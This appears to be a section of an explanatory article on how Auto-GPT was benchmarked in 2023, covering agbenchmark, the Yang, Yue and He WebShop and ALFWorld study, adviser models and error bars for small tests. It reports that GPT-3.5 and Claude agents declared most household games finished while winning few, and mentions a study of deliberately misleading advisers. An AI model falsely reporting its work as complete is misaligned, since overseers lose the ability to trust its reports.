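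Question-answering tests avoid most of these difficulties because they are cheap to run and have definite answers. But a model can often answer without acting, so a good score does not show that the agent loop around it is useful. These tests can also record a wrong answer when the agent failed for reasons unrelated to the question. Wu, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *AutoGen*, gave Auto-GPT an expression with square roots to simplify. After one error it switched to a suitable mathematics library, but its code never printed the result. The researchers stopped the run when it had not corrected this after two turns.

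The remaining candidates were interactive tests for trained models, such as ALFWorld and WebShop. These accept only a few kinds of action, whereas Auto-GPT came with commands for searching the web and writing files. Connecting the two required only engineering work, which Yang and colleagues did within about two months of Auto-GPT's release. Test suites designed for general agents, such as AgentBench and GAIA, followed later in the year.

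### agbenchmark, the project's own test

Auto-GPT's developers created a repository for their own benchmark on 6 April 2023, a week after Auto-GPT's release, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Auto-GPT-Benchmarks*. The resulting package, agbenchmark, gave an agent a task in plain English and a folder to work in, then inspected the files in the folder. It could in principle test any agent because it evaluated only the outcome.

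In the simplest check, the agent had to write the capital of America to a text file. AutoGPT's *Challenges Data Schema of Benchmark* explains the default scoring, which looks for strings that the file must or must not contain. This file had to contain "Washington" and could not contain "New York", "Los Angeles" or "San Francisco". Matching strings takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but a file that read "Washington is not the capital" would pass. For programming tasks, agbenchmark could run the agent's code and check what it printed. It could also have a language model grade the answer.

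The first published version had eleven checks, of which three covered writing, reading and searching files, four covered code, and four covered memory. Auto-GPT failed them all, according to the results on PyPI's *Auto-GPT Benchmark*, while gpt-engineer, a program that writes software from a description, passed two of the seven it attempted. Auto-GPT had saved three web pages for Piltch in April, so a faulty connection between the agent and the test seems a more likely explanation than an inability to write files. The developers warned that the results were "constantly evolving" and later withdrew one release because its file-reading check was broken, according to PyPI's *Auto-GPT Benchmarks*.

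By late July, Auto-GPT was passing some of the checks. A copy of the repository on GitLink (2023), a Chinese code-hosting site, contains two reports on the same nine checks, the first from the evening of 25 July and the second from less than seven hours later.

| Check | What the agent had to do | 25 July | 26 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write file | write the capital of America to a text file | pass | pass |
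| Read file | add a phrase before the existing text in a file | pass | pass |
| Debug code | correct a typing error, with the steps spelled out | pass | pass |
| Simple function | make a function multiply a number by 2 | pass | fail |
| Search | copy the text of a given web page into a file | fail | fail |
| Book price | write down a price from a given web page | not run | not run |
| Book price, faulty link | the same, with part of the address missing | not run | not run |
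| Memory | remember a number while reading four other files | fail | fail |
| Goal divergence | create one file for each of five items, and no others | fail | fail |

Auto-GPT passed four of the nine checks the first time and three the second. The difference was the simple function, which it completed in 48 seconds the first time but did not finish within the limit of about a minute the second. This may have been chance, a slow response from the model or a change to the program. Neither report records which model or version of Auto-GPT was running.

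The failures are also hard to interpret. The program counted both book-price checks as failures without running them, because the first depended on the failed search check and the second on the first. One problem with a web page therefore made the agent fail three of the nine checks. In the memory check, Auto-GPT ran out of time in both runs without creating the file for its answer, so the result does not show whether it had forgotten the number. The goal-divergence check came under "safety", although it tested only whether the agent followed a simple instruction without creating extra files.

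The package version listed in Socket's *agbenchmark* includes a ranking from 25 July 2023. The ranking lists four categories (code, retrieval, memory and safety) and puts Auto-GPT third, behind two other open-source agents, Beebot and mini-agi. With so few checks, a change in one or two results could easily change the order. The difficulty labels were unreliable too. In a report from 18 July, also on GitLink, mini-agi built a working web server, an "advanced" task, but failed a "novice" task that involved copying four numbers.

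The choice of tasks may have put Auto-GPT at a disadvantage. According to AutoGPT's *Auto GPT Benchmarks*, the project asked contributors to submit tasks that the program struggled with, and the developers of agbenchmark planned to draw on these existing challenges. Tasks chosen this way are useful for finding Auto-GPT's faults but a poor basis for comparing it with other agents.

Some of the challenges were faulty. An example in AutoGPT's documentation is to write a simple configuration file for Kubernetes, a system for running software on many computers. The checking code requires the field "kind" to contain the words "Service", "Deployment" and "Pod". In a real Kubernetes file, this field names a single type of object, so a correct answer would fail. According to a note in the code, nobody had beaten the challenge yet.

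Developers can run checks like these after every change to see whether the agent can still read a file or repair a small program. An agent that consistently fails them, when the tests themselves aren't broken, is unlikely to manage longer tasks. But passing them is weak evidence that an agent makes good decisions. The debugging task listed its own steps (run the test, read the code, change it, repeat), and most of the others needed only a few obvious actions. None required the agent to search an unfamiliar room or compare products after seeing only some of those available.

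The developers last changed the separate repository on 9 December 2023 and later archived it. They kept the benchmark itself, which moved into the main Auto-GPT repository, according to SourcePulse's *Auto-GPT-Benchmarks*. A public leaderboard used its results, and an agent called evo.ninja took first place. In September 2024, AutoGPT moved the benchmark and the original agent into a folder named "classic" to make room for a new product. By then, agbenchmark had not become a standard for the field.

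### Fitting Auto-GPT to MiniWoB++

Wu and colleagues tried to run Auto-GPT on an established test, MiniWoB++, a collection of small web tasks such as ticking the right boxes in a list or expanding part of a page and clicking "Submit". It dates from *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (2018), which used it to study agents that learned from demonstrations and rewards. An agent taking the test reads the page's code and responds with mouse and keyboard actions in a fixed format.

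Wu and colleagues found it hard to get Auto-GPT to follow the instructions for using MiniWoB++, and saw "no clear path to extend it". They gave no score and did not describe what they had tried. They were also presenting a rival system, AutoGen, in which several agents work by exchanging messages, so they had little reason to persist. Their account is evidence that Auto-GPT was hard to adapt to the benchmark, but it does not show how well Auto-GPT would have done on the tasks once adapted.

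Their own system also had to be adapted to MiniWoB++. One agent chose the actions, and a second, which they had customised for the benchmark, carried them out and returned the results. The pair succeeded in 52.8% of attempts on 49 tasks, 3.6% less than a method designed for the benchmark. On a task with many checkboxes, it failed five times out of ten, mainly because its actions contained characters that the test could not process, so some of its failures had little to do with poor decisions.

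Wu and colleagues' experiment with ALFWorld suggests how much fitting can matter. Their program compared each reply with the valid commands and carried out the most similar one, so a badly worded command could still work. They then added an agent that supplied basic rules, such as having to take an object before examining it. It supplied them at the start and whenever the main agent had chosen the same action three times in a row. The average success rate on the 134 unseen tasks rose from 54% to 69%, with GPT-3.5 as the model in both cases. Wu and colleagues had chosen the rules after studying failed attempts, so part of the gain came from their knowledge of the game.

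Adapting a benchmark to an agent can even determine which tasks are in the test. *From Pixels to UI Actions* (2023) could use only 59 of the 104 tasks then in MiniWoB++, because the others did not work with its system's format for observations and actions. Scrolling, for instance, was difficult to translate into that format. Most earlier studies had also used only some of the tasks, so two success rates reported for MiniWoB++ may cover different sets of tasks.

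Current models can easily do many of these tasks. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) reports that an open model with 27 billion parameters had already mastered many categories, though it completed only 42 of 100 tasks from four harder groups at the first attempt. In 2023, how easily Auto-GPT could be adapted to such tasks depended heavily on who was adapting it. Yang and colleagues considered it easy to adapt to shopping and household tasks. They presented each permitted action to Auto-GPT as a tool and added one to three examples.

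## June 2023: the study by Yang, Yue and He

Hui Yang and Sifu Yue of Amazon and Yunzhong He of Kaito.ai ran Auto-GPT on four language models: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, an early version of Anthropic's Claude, and Vicuna, an open model. They compared it in WebShop and ALFWorld with imitation learners, small models that had learned to copy expert actions. With GPT-4, Auto-GPT did about as well as the imitation learner in WebShop and clearly better in ALFWorld. With the other three models, it did worse than the imitation learners in both environments. The researchers also had the imitation learners suggest actions to the language models, a method they called *Additional Opinions*. The suggestions helped GPT-4 somewhat in both environments but more than halved GPT-3.5's success in ALFWorld.

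### The set-up

Yang and colleagues changed little in Auto-GPT. They entered each task's text as the agent's goal and described the possible actions as tools, like Auto-GPT's own commands for searching the web or writing files. In the shopping task, the turns printed in the paper show one tool for searching and one for clicking a button. In the household task, a single tool passed commands such as "take soapbar 1 from countertop 1" to the game. The prompt also listed the commands available at that moment. BUTLER, the household agent that Shridhar and colleagues trained in 2020, had to write its commands without such a list.

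The agents did poorly when given only descriptions of the tools. Performance improved "significantly" when the researchers added one to three examples of how to use them, although they gave no figures for this comparison. Unlike the examples in ReAct's prompts, these did not show a whole household task from start to finish.

The researchers may not have used the original Auto-GPT code. The household turns printed in their paper contain message labels from the LangChain library, which had its own version of Auto-GPT. That version uses the same prompt template and loop but works with models from different companies, so the researchers could have replaced GPT-4 with Claude without rewriting the agent. If they used it, the original program might score differently.

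All the language models ran at a *temperature* of 0.01. Temperature controls how much chance affects a model's choice of the next word, and this close to zero the model writes the most probable word almost every time. In the shop, the scores of agents without advice varied so little that the researchers ran each of these agents only once. Scores varied slightly more for agents with advice, so the researchers ran each of those twice and took the average.

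The shop test used WebShop's first 50 requests, and the household test used all 134 ALFWorld games in unseen rooms. The imitation learners could take up to 100 steps per shop request and 50 per household game, while Auto-GPT could take up to 20 and 35.

For the shop, the researchers tested the imitation learner from Yao and colleagues with and without access to the product images. The version without images is the fairer comparison, because the language models received only text. For the household, they used the part of BUTLER that plays the text games, with and without beam search, which it uses to try other commands after a failure.

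### Results in the shop

| Shopper | Success rate | Task score | Purchase rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule (buy the first result) | 6.0% | 44.6 | 100% | 6.0% |
| Imitation learner, text only | 21.3% | 56.1 | 100% | 21.3% |
| Imitation learner, text and images | 22.7% | 57.7 | 100% | 22.7% |
| Auto-GPT with Claude | 14.0% | 47.6 | 96% | 14.6% |
| Auto-GPT with GPT-3.5 | 12.0% | 43.8 | 86% | 14.0% |
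| Auto-GPT with GPT-4 | 24.0% | 46.1 | 68% | 35.3% |
| Auto-GPT with Vicuna | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4 fulfilled 12 of the 50 requests, Claude fulfilled 7, and GPT-3.5 fulfilled 6. Yang and colleagues describe GPT-4 as superior to both imitation learners, but the better of the two averaged just over 11, a difference of less than one request. Vicuna scored zero because it could not write its replies in the format the scaffold requires, so its score does not show how well it would have chosen products.

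The *purchase rate* is the share of episodes in which the agent bought something. *Precision* is the share of those purchases that met every requirement. The success rate is the product of the two:

success rate = purchase rate × precision

For GPT-4 this gives 0.68 × 0.353 = 0.24. It bought something in 34 episodes, making 12 correct purchases and 22 wrong ones, and bought nothing in the other 16. The imitation learner with images bought something in every episode, making 11 correct purchases and about 39 wrong ones.

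WebShop's task score doesn't reflect this difference. Because it gives partial credit for unsuitable purchases, buying something never scores lower than buying nothing. This is why the imitation learner has a higher task score than GPT-4 (57.7 against 46.1) despite its slightly lower success rate. If we count only the episodes with a purchase, GPT-4's average rises to about 68. The researchers argued that a real customer might prefer an agent that buys nothing to one that buys something unsuitable, and they considered precision a better guide in such cases.

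The argument depends on how bad a wrong purchase is for the customer. Suppose a correct purchase is worth v to the customer and a wrong one is worth −c, perhaps because of the trouble of sending it back. Over 50 requests, GPT-4 is then worth 12v − 22c and the imitation learner about 11v − 39c, so GPT-4 is better however small or large c is. The size of c does matter when comparing the two weaker models. Claude made 7 correct purchases and 41 wrong ones, and GPT-3.5 made 6 and 37. Claude's one extra correct purchase outweighs its four extra wrong ones only if c is less than a quarter of v.

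It is also unclear how many of GPT-4's 16 episodes without a purchase were decisions not to buy. An agent that had rejected every product and one that was still comparing products at step 20 would both count as not buying. The researchers mention the shorter step limit as one reason for Auto-GPT's lower task scores, but they do not separate the two cases. Every WebShop request has at least one suitable product, so an agent that gave up had always missed one. To show that an agent is good at declining, the benchmark would need some requests that the shop cannot fulfil.

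Claude replied faster than GPT-3.5 and much faster than GPT-4, and the researchers suggested it for shopping tasks in which a customer is waiting. They recommended GPT-4 for the household tasks because its large lead there outweighed its slower replies.

### Results in the household

| Agent | Games won (of 134) | Success rate | Completion rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation learner without beam search | 24 | 17.9% | 17.9% | 100% |
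| Imitation learner | 41 | 30.6% | 44.1% | 100% |
| Auto-GPT with Claude | 11 | 8.2% | 79.1% | 10.4% |
| Auto-GPT with GPT-3.5 | 10 | 7.5% | 86.6% | 7.8% |
| Auto-GPT with GPT-4 | 65 | 48.5% | 58.2% | 62.8% |
| Auto-GPT with Vicuna | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4 won 24 more games than the imitation learner, with fewer steps to do it in. This is a much firmer result than its lead in the shop. Claude and GPT-3.5 won about a quarter as many games as the imitation learner. (The text of the study swaps their success rates, but the counts of games won agree with the table.)

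The completion rate appears to be the share of games that the agent declared finished. GPT-3.5 declared about 116 of the 134 games finished but won only 10. Claude declared 106 finished but won only 11. Avram Piltch had seen the same fault in April. An evaluator who relied on the agents' own reports would have ranked GPT-3.5 first and GPT-4 last of the three. The imitation learner could not make this mistake because its games ended only when it won or ran out of steps, so its precision was guaranteed to be 100%.

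The last two columns are inconsistent, however. Precision multiplied by the completion rate should give the success rate, as it does in the shop, but for GPT-4 the result is 37% instead of 48.5%. The imitation learner's figures also conflict, because it cannot have completed 44.1% of the games and won 30.6% if every completed game was a success. The researchers do not explain the discrepancy. The count of games won is the safest figure to use, and it shows that most of GPT-3.5's and Claude's declarations were false.

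Yang and colleagues suggested that Claude and GPT-3.5 did badly because their prompts contained no complete example games. A goal such as "heat the mug and put the mug on the countertop" leaves out how to heat a mug, and these two models had trouble working out the steps. The researchers expected more examples to help.

Other experiments partly support this explanation. Yao, Zhao and colleagues, who put two complete games in each prompt, had averaged 57% with PaLM. Wu and colleagues got 54% from GPT-3.5 in a different scaffold, so the model could do much better in the household than the 7.5% it scored with Auto-GPT. But *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) found that ReAct's examples help when someone has chosen them to suit the task. Examples may therefore raise the score without making the model much better at tasks that differ from them.

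Prompted agents have since scored far above GPT-4's 48.5%. *Reflect before Act* (2025) describes an agent that reviews its earlier actions before taking each new one. It succeeded on every game in four of the six task types.

### The Additional Opinions algorithm

The idea of giving the agent advice came from psychology. *The Benefit of Additional Opinions* (Yaniv, 2004) summarised theory and experiments on people who ask for others' views before making a judgement. Even a few opinions make the judgement more accurate, but the benefit shrinks if the advisers are biased or their opinions are correlated. People also tend to give their own opinion too much weight and to discount dissenters.

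Yang and colleagues used the imitation learner as the adviser. Each step of the agent's loop went as follows:

1. The scaffold puts the goal and the general instructions into the prompt, as usual.
2. The imitation learner looks at the current situation and proposes one action or five.
3. The scaffold adds the proposals to the prompt as suggestions for the next command, followed by the sentence "Please use this suggestion as a reference and make your own judgement."
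4. If the imitation learner has nothing to propose, the scaffold adds only the usual request for the next command.
5. The language model writes its thoughts and a command, which may or may not be one of those suggested.
6. The scaffold carries out the command, and the cycle starts again.

In the notation for policies used earlier, the agent now chooses its action from

π(aₜ | u, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ, s₁, …, sₖ), with k = 1 or 5,

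where s₁ to sₖ are the suggestions. The language model itself does not change. Knowledge that the small model gained in training reaches the large one as text, so the method also works with models like GPT-4 that outsiders can use but cannot retrain. The researchers called it a lightweight form of supervised learning for this reason.

In the shopping task, the adviser had less information than the agent it advised. Yao and colleagues built it with one model that writes search queries from only the customer's request and another that chooses buttons from only the current page. Neither model receives a record of earlier searches or rejected products. When Yao and colleagues tried adding some history, the task score fell slightly, from 59.9 to 57.3.

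Both models also make some of their choices at random. The first picks one of its five best queries, and the second draws a button according to the probabilities it calculates. Always taking the top choice could leave the shopper going back and forth between the same pages. When used as an adviser, such a model will sometimes suggest a poor action even when it scores another one higher.

### What the advice did in the shop

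In the table below, each cell gives the result without advice, then with one suggestion per step, then with five.

| Model | Success rate | Task score | Purchase rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 14 → 24 → 22% | 47.6 → 48.6 → 52.0 | 96 → 89 → 96% | 14.6 → 27.0 → 22.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 12 → 20 → 23% | 43.8 → 47.7 → 52.8 | 86 → 83 → 82% | 14.0 → 24.1 → 27.9% |
| GPT-4 | 24 → 30 → 32% | 46.1 → 56.2 → 61.6 | 68 → 83 → 86% | 35.3 → 36.1 → 37.2% |

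All three models did better with advice. Yang and colleagues found GPT-4's improvement the most interesting, because GPT-4 was already slightly better than its adviser. They suspected that GPT-4 is biased when it decides alone and that other opinions help correct its biases, but they called the underlying mechanism "still elusive".

A simpler explanation may be that the adviser's suggestions moved GPT-4 towards the "Buy" button before the 20 steps were up. Nearly all of the gain from one suggestion came from GPT-4 completing more purchases, while its precision hardly changed. If precision had stayed at exactly 35.3% while the purchase rate rose to 83%, the success rate would have been 29%, almost the 30% that the researchers measured. The adviser had learned from sessions that ended in a purchase, and it bought something in every episode when it shopped alone.

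By the researchers' own standard, the advice had mixed results. With five suggestions, GPT-4 averaged 16 correct purchases and 27 wrong ones, compared with 12 and 22 without advice. Because the advice added four correct purchases and five wrong ones, it helps overall only if the loss from a wrong purchase is less than four-fifths of the gain from a correct one.

Claude and GPT-3.5 benefited differently. They did not buy more often, but more of their purchases were correct. They performed only about as well as their adviser, an imitation learner with a success rate of 22.7% and a higher task score than either of them. Only GPT-4 clearly did better with the adviser than the adviser did alone.

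Five suggestions gave slightly better results than one for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, but a slightly lower success rate for Claude. The researchers write of opinions from "various weak learners", but all five came from the same imitation learner. By Yaniv's account, correlated opinions like these should add less than those of five independent advisers. The researchers did not test a group of different advisers.

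To check that the content of the advice mattered, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 one random suggestion at each step. Its success rate halved, from 12% to 6%, and its task score fell from 43.8 to 22.3. The gains therefore required more than a longer prompt with a suggestion in it. GPT-3.5 did not choose worse products, since its precision barely changed, at 13.6%, but its purchase rate dropped from 86% to 44%. It seems to have kept following the suggestions until it ran out of steps. The researchers did not repeat this test with GPT-4, so its resistance to useless advice in the shop is unknown.

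### Following and rejecting suggestions

The researchers also counted how often each model's action matched a suggestion. In the shop the models usually followed the advice. GPT-4 was the most independent, but it still matched the single suggestion 54.9% of the time. With five suggestions, it matched at least one 60.2% of the time, and the researchers thought this rise might partly explain the higher success rate. This is weak evidence, though, because an agent that ignored the advice would also match more often with more suggestions.

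A match between the adviser's suggestion and GPT-4's choice does not show that the advice changed anything. In one printed turn, the customer wanted a folding storage ottoman in faux leather, 60 × 40 × 40 cm, for less than $160. The adviser suggested the fourth product on the page, at $139.42, and GPT-4 clicked on it, reasoning that it "matches the size, material, and price requirements". The visible part of the product's title gave the size as 40 × 40. The right size might still have been available, since WebShop often lists sizes as options on the product page, but GPT-4 had no evidence of that yet. It wrote "N/A" in the field for self-criticism. It is impossible to tell whether GPT-4 would have made the same choice without the suggestion, because the study contains no turn from the same page without advice.

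A better example of helpful advice comes from the household game, where GPT-4 had to clean a bar of soap and put it on the countertop. At cabinet 3, it tried to open cabinet 4, and the game returned "Nothing happens". The adviser suggested going to countertop 1. GPT-4 agreed, on the grounds that it had checked all the cabinets, although it had failed to open the last one. In what appears to be the next turn of the same game, it found the soap on the countertop. The adviser then suggested putting a hand towel there, but GPT-4 rejected this as irrelevant to the task and picked up the soap.

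### What the advice did in the household

| Model | Games won without advice | Games won with advice | Success rate with advice | Suggestions not followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 11 | 12 | 9.0% | 81.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 10 | 4 | 3.0% | 76.9% |
| GPT-4 | 65 | 69 | 51.5% | 85.4% |

With 134 games to run and limited resources, the researchers tested only one suggestion per step here. GPT-4 won four more games and Claude one more, while GPT-3.5, which had won few games before, won fewer than half as many.

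Getting stuck was a serious weakness of the household adviser. Yang and colleagues printed some of the games it played alone. In one, it had to put a mug on a desk. It went to shelf 5, then shelf 2, then back to shelf 5, where it repeated "go to shelf 5" until it had used all 50 steps. In another, it had to put a pepper shaker in a drawer, but it put a salt shaker there instead and spent almost all its remaining steps going to cabinet 2. It did much better when the object was easy to find. In one such game, it took a pan from a countertop, cleaned it at the sink and put it on another countertop without wasting a move.

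The researchers attribute some of this unevenness to the type of task, citing success rates of 100% for cooling things and 24% for placing two objects. But those figures, from Shridhar and colleagues, are for separate agents, each trained on one task type. The adviser's overall score suggests that it was the single agent trained on all six types, which may have had different strengths.

GPT-3.5 was vulnerable to the repetition. In the task of examining a mug under a desk lamp, it had moved on from shelf 2 to shelf 3 when it played without advice. When it played with advice, the adviser suggested going to shelf 2, although GPT-3.5 was already there and the game had just replied "Nothing happens". In the self-criticism field, which is meant to catch mistakes, GPT-3.5 wrote that it should have been more thorough the first time, and it used this as a reason to go to shelf 2 again.

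GPT-3.5 departed from more than three-quarters of the suggestions, but it still followed about eight in a full game of 35 steps. A few wasted moves may be enough to make an agent lose track of its search or run out of time. GPT-4 followed fewer suggestions, about five in a full game, and the researchers thought it chose better which ones to follow. They thought it used its memory of the game and the task description to judge whether a suggestion was relevant, and could take the useful first move from a series that then became repetitive.

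This would explain why the same method had such different effects. In the shop, the adviser usually narrowed the choice to something reasonable, so even a model that followed it uncritically did better. In the household, a model had to recognise bad advice to benefit from the good. Yaniv found that people tend to trust their own opinion too much, but GPT-3.5 seems to have trusted the adviser too much.

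### Later advisers

Researchers are still using small models to advise large ones, but recent designs don't simply offer the next command at every step. The adviser in *AdviSD* (2026) can decline to give advice, in which case nothing is added to the prompt. Its training also marks advice as unnecessary if the agent was already on the right track. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026), an agent that searches for evidence to answer questions decides when to ask for advice. It is told to consider asking when sources conflict or repeated searches lead nowhere, and not merely because it has reached a certain step. Either change might have prevented some of the repeated suggestions about shelf 2 that GPT-3.5 received.

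The content of the advice has changed too. In *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026), the adviser supplies general know-how for the task, and the large model works out the actions itself. On a finance benchmark, the advice made each query 23% more expensive, but the agent with advice still cost 37% less than the same agent in its high-effort setting, and scored higher. The 2023 study gives no comparable cost figures, so it does not show whether advice was a better use of money than, for example, a higher step limit.

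Bad advice remains a problem for much stronger models. *Under the Influence* (2026) tested agents with an adviser that deliberately tried to mislead them. Claude Opus 4.8's performance fell by 75% in a web-navigation task, but by only 10% in a code-merging task. The models could generally tell good advice from bad when they estimated the value of the suggested actions, but this was apparently not enough to protect them. A hostile adviser is a harder test than BUTLER, which only got stuck.

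### The researchers' claims and stated limits

Yang and colleagues said they were the first to show that Auto-GPT adapts easily to online decision-making tasks that resemble real ones. They concluded that GPT-4 was the best of the four models for such an agent. They presented Additional Opinions as a lightweight way to add supervised learning without retraining the language model.

The evidence for GPT-4 is good on the household tasks but weaker on the shopping tasks. The claim of easy adaptation is fair for these two environments, which needed only a goal, a few tools and some examples. It may not hold for many others, since Wu and colleagues thought that Auto-GPT's limited extensibility made it unsuitable for tasks with complex rules.

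In their discussion, the researchers wrote that Auto-GPT with GPT-4 outperforms "supervised state-of-the-art IL models" (IL stands for imitation learning) and has potential for practical use. The first claim is wrong for ALFWorld. Two years earlier, Micheli and Fleuret's GPT-2, also trained by imitation, succeeded on 95% of the tasks in unseen rooms. The imitation learner that Auto-GPT beat in the study was much weaker. In practical use, an agent that fails two-thirds of its shopping requests even with advice would need close supervision.

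They also proposed untested uses for Additional Opinions. Many companies already have a recommendation system that ranks films or songs for each user. Its top choices could be given as suggestions to a language model, which would decide what to show and explain why. The shop results give some support for this, because the adviser there also narrowed a long list of products. But given the household results, it would be worth testing the combination against the recommendation system alone, especially if the language model is weak.

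The researchers acknowledged that two environments cannot represent the range of real situations and called their work a starting point. They recommended careful evaluation before anyone gives potentially misleading advice to a model.

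## What the 2023 numbers can and cannot support

Yang and colleagues published their success rates without error bars. Each score on the shopping task comes from only 50 requests, so one more correct purchase raises it by two percentage points. Chance could account for both GPT-4's lead over the imitation learner on that task and its gain from advice. GPT-4's lead on the household task is much larger and is unlikely to be luck, but its size depends on the baseline and the contents of the prompt.

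### Error bars for 50 requests

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger set of similar tasks. The score on the sample is an estimate of the score on the whole set, and the *standard error* measures how far such estimates typically fall from the true value. For a success rate p on n tasks, it is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

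For GPT-4 in the shop, p is 0.24 and n is 50, which gives a standard error of 6 percentage points. A *95% confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. The simplest method is to take the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives 12% to 36% here.

That method assumes that averages follow a bell curve, which is only approximately true for small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated benchmarks where they knew the true success rate. With 100 questions, the supposed 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is

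( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ), with z = 1.96.

The Wilson interval for GPT-4 is 14% to 37%. This is close to the interval from the simple method, but the two methods differ more for extreme scores. Vicuna fulfilled none of its 50 requests, so the simple method gives an interval of zero width, as if Vicuna were certain to fail every future request. The Wilson interval for Vicuna is 0% to 7%.

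The imitation learner with images scored 22.7%, which is what 34 successes in three runs of 50 requests would give. GPT-4's lead over it is therefore about two-thirds of a request in a run of 50. If two agents' results are independent, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(SE_A² + SE_B²). By convention, a difference should be at least about twice that standard error before anyone rules out chance. Two equally good agents would differ by that much about one time in twenty.

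| Comparison | Successes | Difference in points | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop: GPT-4 against imitation learner | 12 against 11.3 of 50 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Shop: GPT-4 against Claude | 12 against 7 of 50 | 10 | 1.3 |
| Shop: GPT-4 with five suggestions against none | 16 against 12 of 50 | 8 | 0.9 |
| Shop: GPT-3.5 with five suggestions against none | 11.5 against 6 of 50 | 11 | 1.5 |
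| Household: GPT-4 against imitation learner | 65 against 41 of 134 | 17.9 | 3.0 |
| Household: GPT-4 against Claude | 65 against 11 of 134 | 40.3 | 8.2 |
| Household: GPT-4 with one suggestion against none | 69 against 65 of 134 | 3.0 | 0.5 |

None of the differences in the shop reaches two standard errors, but that does not mean the agents were equally good. The Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues gives the probability that one agent is better than another, if we start by assuming that every success rate is equally likely. It gives about an 80% chance that five suggestions help GPT-4 in the shop. The chance that GPT-4 shops better than the imitation learner is between 55% and 60%, so the study provides almost no evidence about which is better.

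Yang and colleagues also describe GPT-4's precision in the shop as "significantly higher" than that of the other agents. GPT-4 made 12 correct purchases out of 34. The Wilson interval for that rate is 21% to 52%, which includes the imitation learner's 22.7%.

Some changes in behaviour are much clearer than the changes in success. With random suggestions, GPT-3.5's successes fell from 6 to 3, which could easily be chance, but its purchases fell from 43 to 22, a drop of almost five standard errors.

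Miller also gives a formula for the number of tasks an experiment needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the usual threshold, it is roughly

n = 7.85 × V / δ²,

where V is the variance of the difference on a single task. If advice really raises GPT-4 from 24% to 32%, and the results are independent, V is 0.40 and the experiment needs about 490 requests. WebShop's full test set has 500. With 50 requests, a true improvement of this size would pass the threshold only about one time in seven, and an 80% chance of detection would require a jump from 24% to about 50%.

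### Comparing agents on the same tasks

The calculations above ignore the fact that every agent in the shop received the same 50 requests. Some requests are hard for everyone, and a comparison of two agents request by request removes that shared difficulty from the noise. Miller recommends this *paired* comparison whenever two models take the same test. If the scores on individual tasks have a correlation of ρ, the standard error of the difference becomes

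√( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ SE_A SE_B ).

With a correlation of 0.5, an experiment to detect the eight-point gain would need about 245 requests instead of 490.

When each result is either a success or a failure, a paired test needs two counts: the requests on which only the first agent succeeded and those on which only the second did. Requests with the same outcome for both don't help show which agent is better. Yang and colleagues give only the totals, which could come from very different pairs of counts. For example, GPT-4's successes rose from 12 to 16 with advice. The advice might have fixed four failures and caused none, or fixed twelve and caused eight.

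| Failures that advice fixed | Successes that advice spoiled | Probability of a split at least this uneven by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 12.5% |
| 12 | 8 | 50% |

The probabilities come from treating each changed request as a fair coin toss, as it would be if advice made no difference on average. Four tosses all land on the same side with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 12.5%. This is the most favourable case possible for totals of 12 and 16, and it misses the usual 5% threshold, so GPT-4's gain would not be convincing whatever the missing counts were. Getting below 5% takes at least six changes, all in the same direction. The 16 is an average of two runs, but this calculation treats it as a single run. For the same four requests, the bell-curve formula gives 2.1 standard errors, just enough to pass the 5% threshold, which illustrates why Bowyer and colleagues distrust the formula for small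 samples.

The missing counts matter less for the household games, because GPT-4 won 24 more of them than the imitation learner. Its lead is 2.3 standard errors in the least favourable case, where the two never won the same game, and 4.9 if GPT-4 won every game the imitation learner won, plus 24 others.

### One run at a low temperature

In the shop, Yang and colleagues relied on single runs of the agents without advice and did not report how small the variation between runs was. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this variation for coding agents in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent repairs a reported fault in a software project and automated tests check the repair. They ran each of the twelve combinations of three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings ten times.

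The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation, because the software that runs a model can round numbers and group requests differently each time. Two runs of a task often diverged within the first few percent of their text. A small difference changed what the agent saw next and could lead it to a different solution.

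One of these agents, at temperature zero, averaged 22.3%, close to GPT-4's score on the shopping tasks. Its ten runs ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. With 50 tasks instead of 500, the same randomness per task would give a standard deviation of about 5.7 points, or nearly three tasks. This estimate is rough because shopping is a different kind of task, but 5.7 points is much larger than GPT-4's lead over the imitation learner.

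The interval of 14% to 37% already allows for both this randomness and the luck of which requests are in the test. Repeating the run would reduce only the first. In Miller's example, where question difficulty varies evenly from certain failure to certain success, a second run cuts the variance of the score by a third, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. Adding new requests reduces both kinds of uncertainty, so a benchmark with hundreds of unused requests usually benefits more from using those than from repeating the first 50 many times.

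Repeated runs show how consistent an agent is. An agent that fulfils 24% of 50 requests might always fulfil the same 12, or it might have a 24% chance on each one. A customer who can try again would prefer the second kind of agent. One agent tested by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34.4% of tasks in an average run, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% in all five.

Lowering the temperature can also change an agent's performance. In one of the two scaffolds, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at zero. Devstral-2 did equally well at both of its settings in the same scaffold. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, partly because doing so can change performance. The 2023 scores therefore apply to the four models at a temperature of almost zero, and a different setting might have helped some of them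 more than others.

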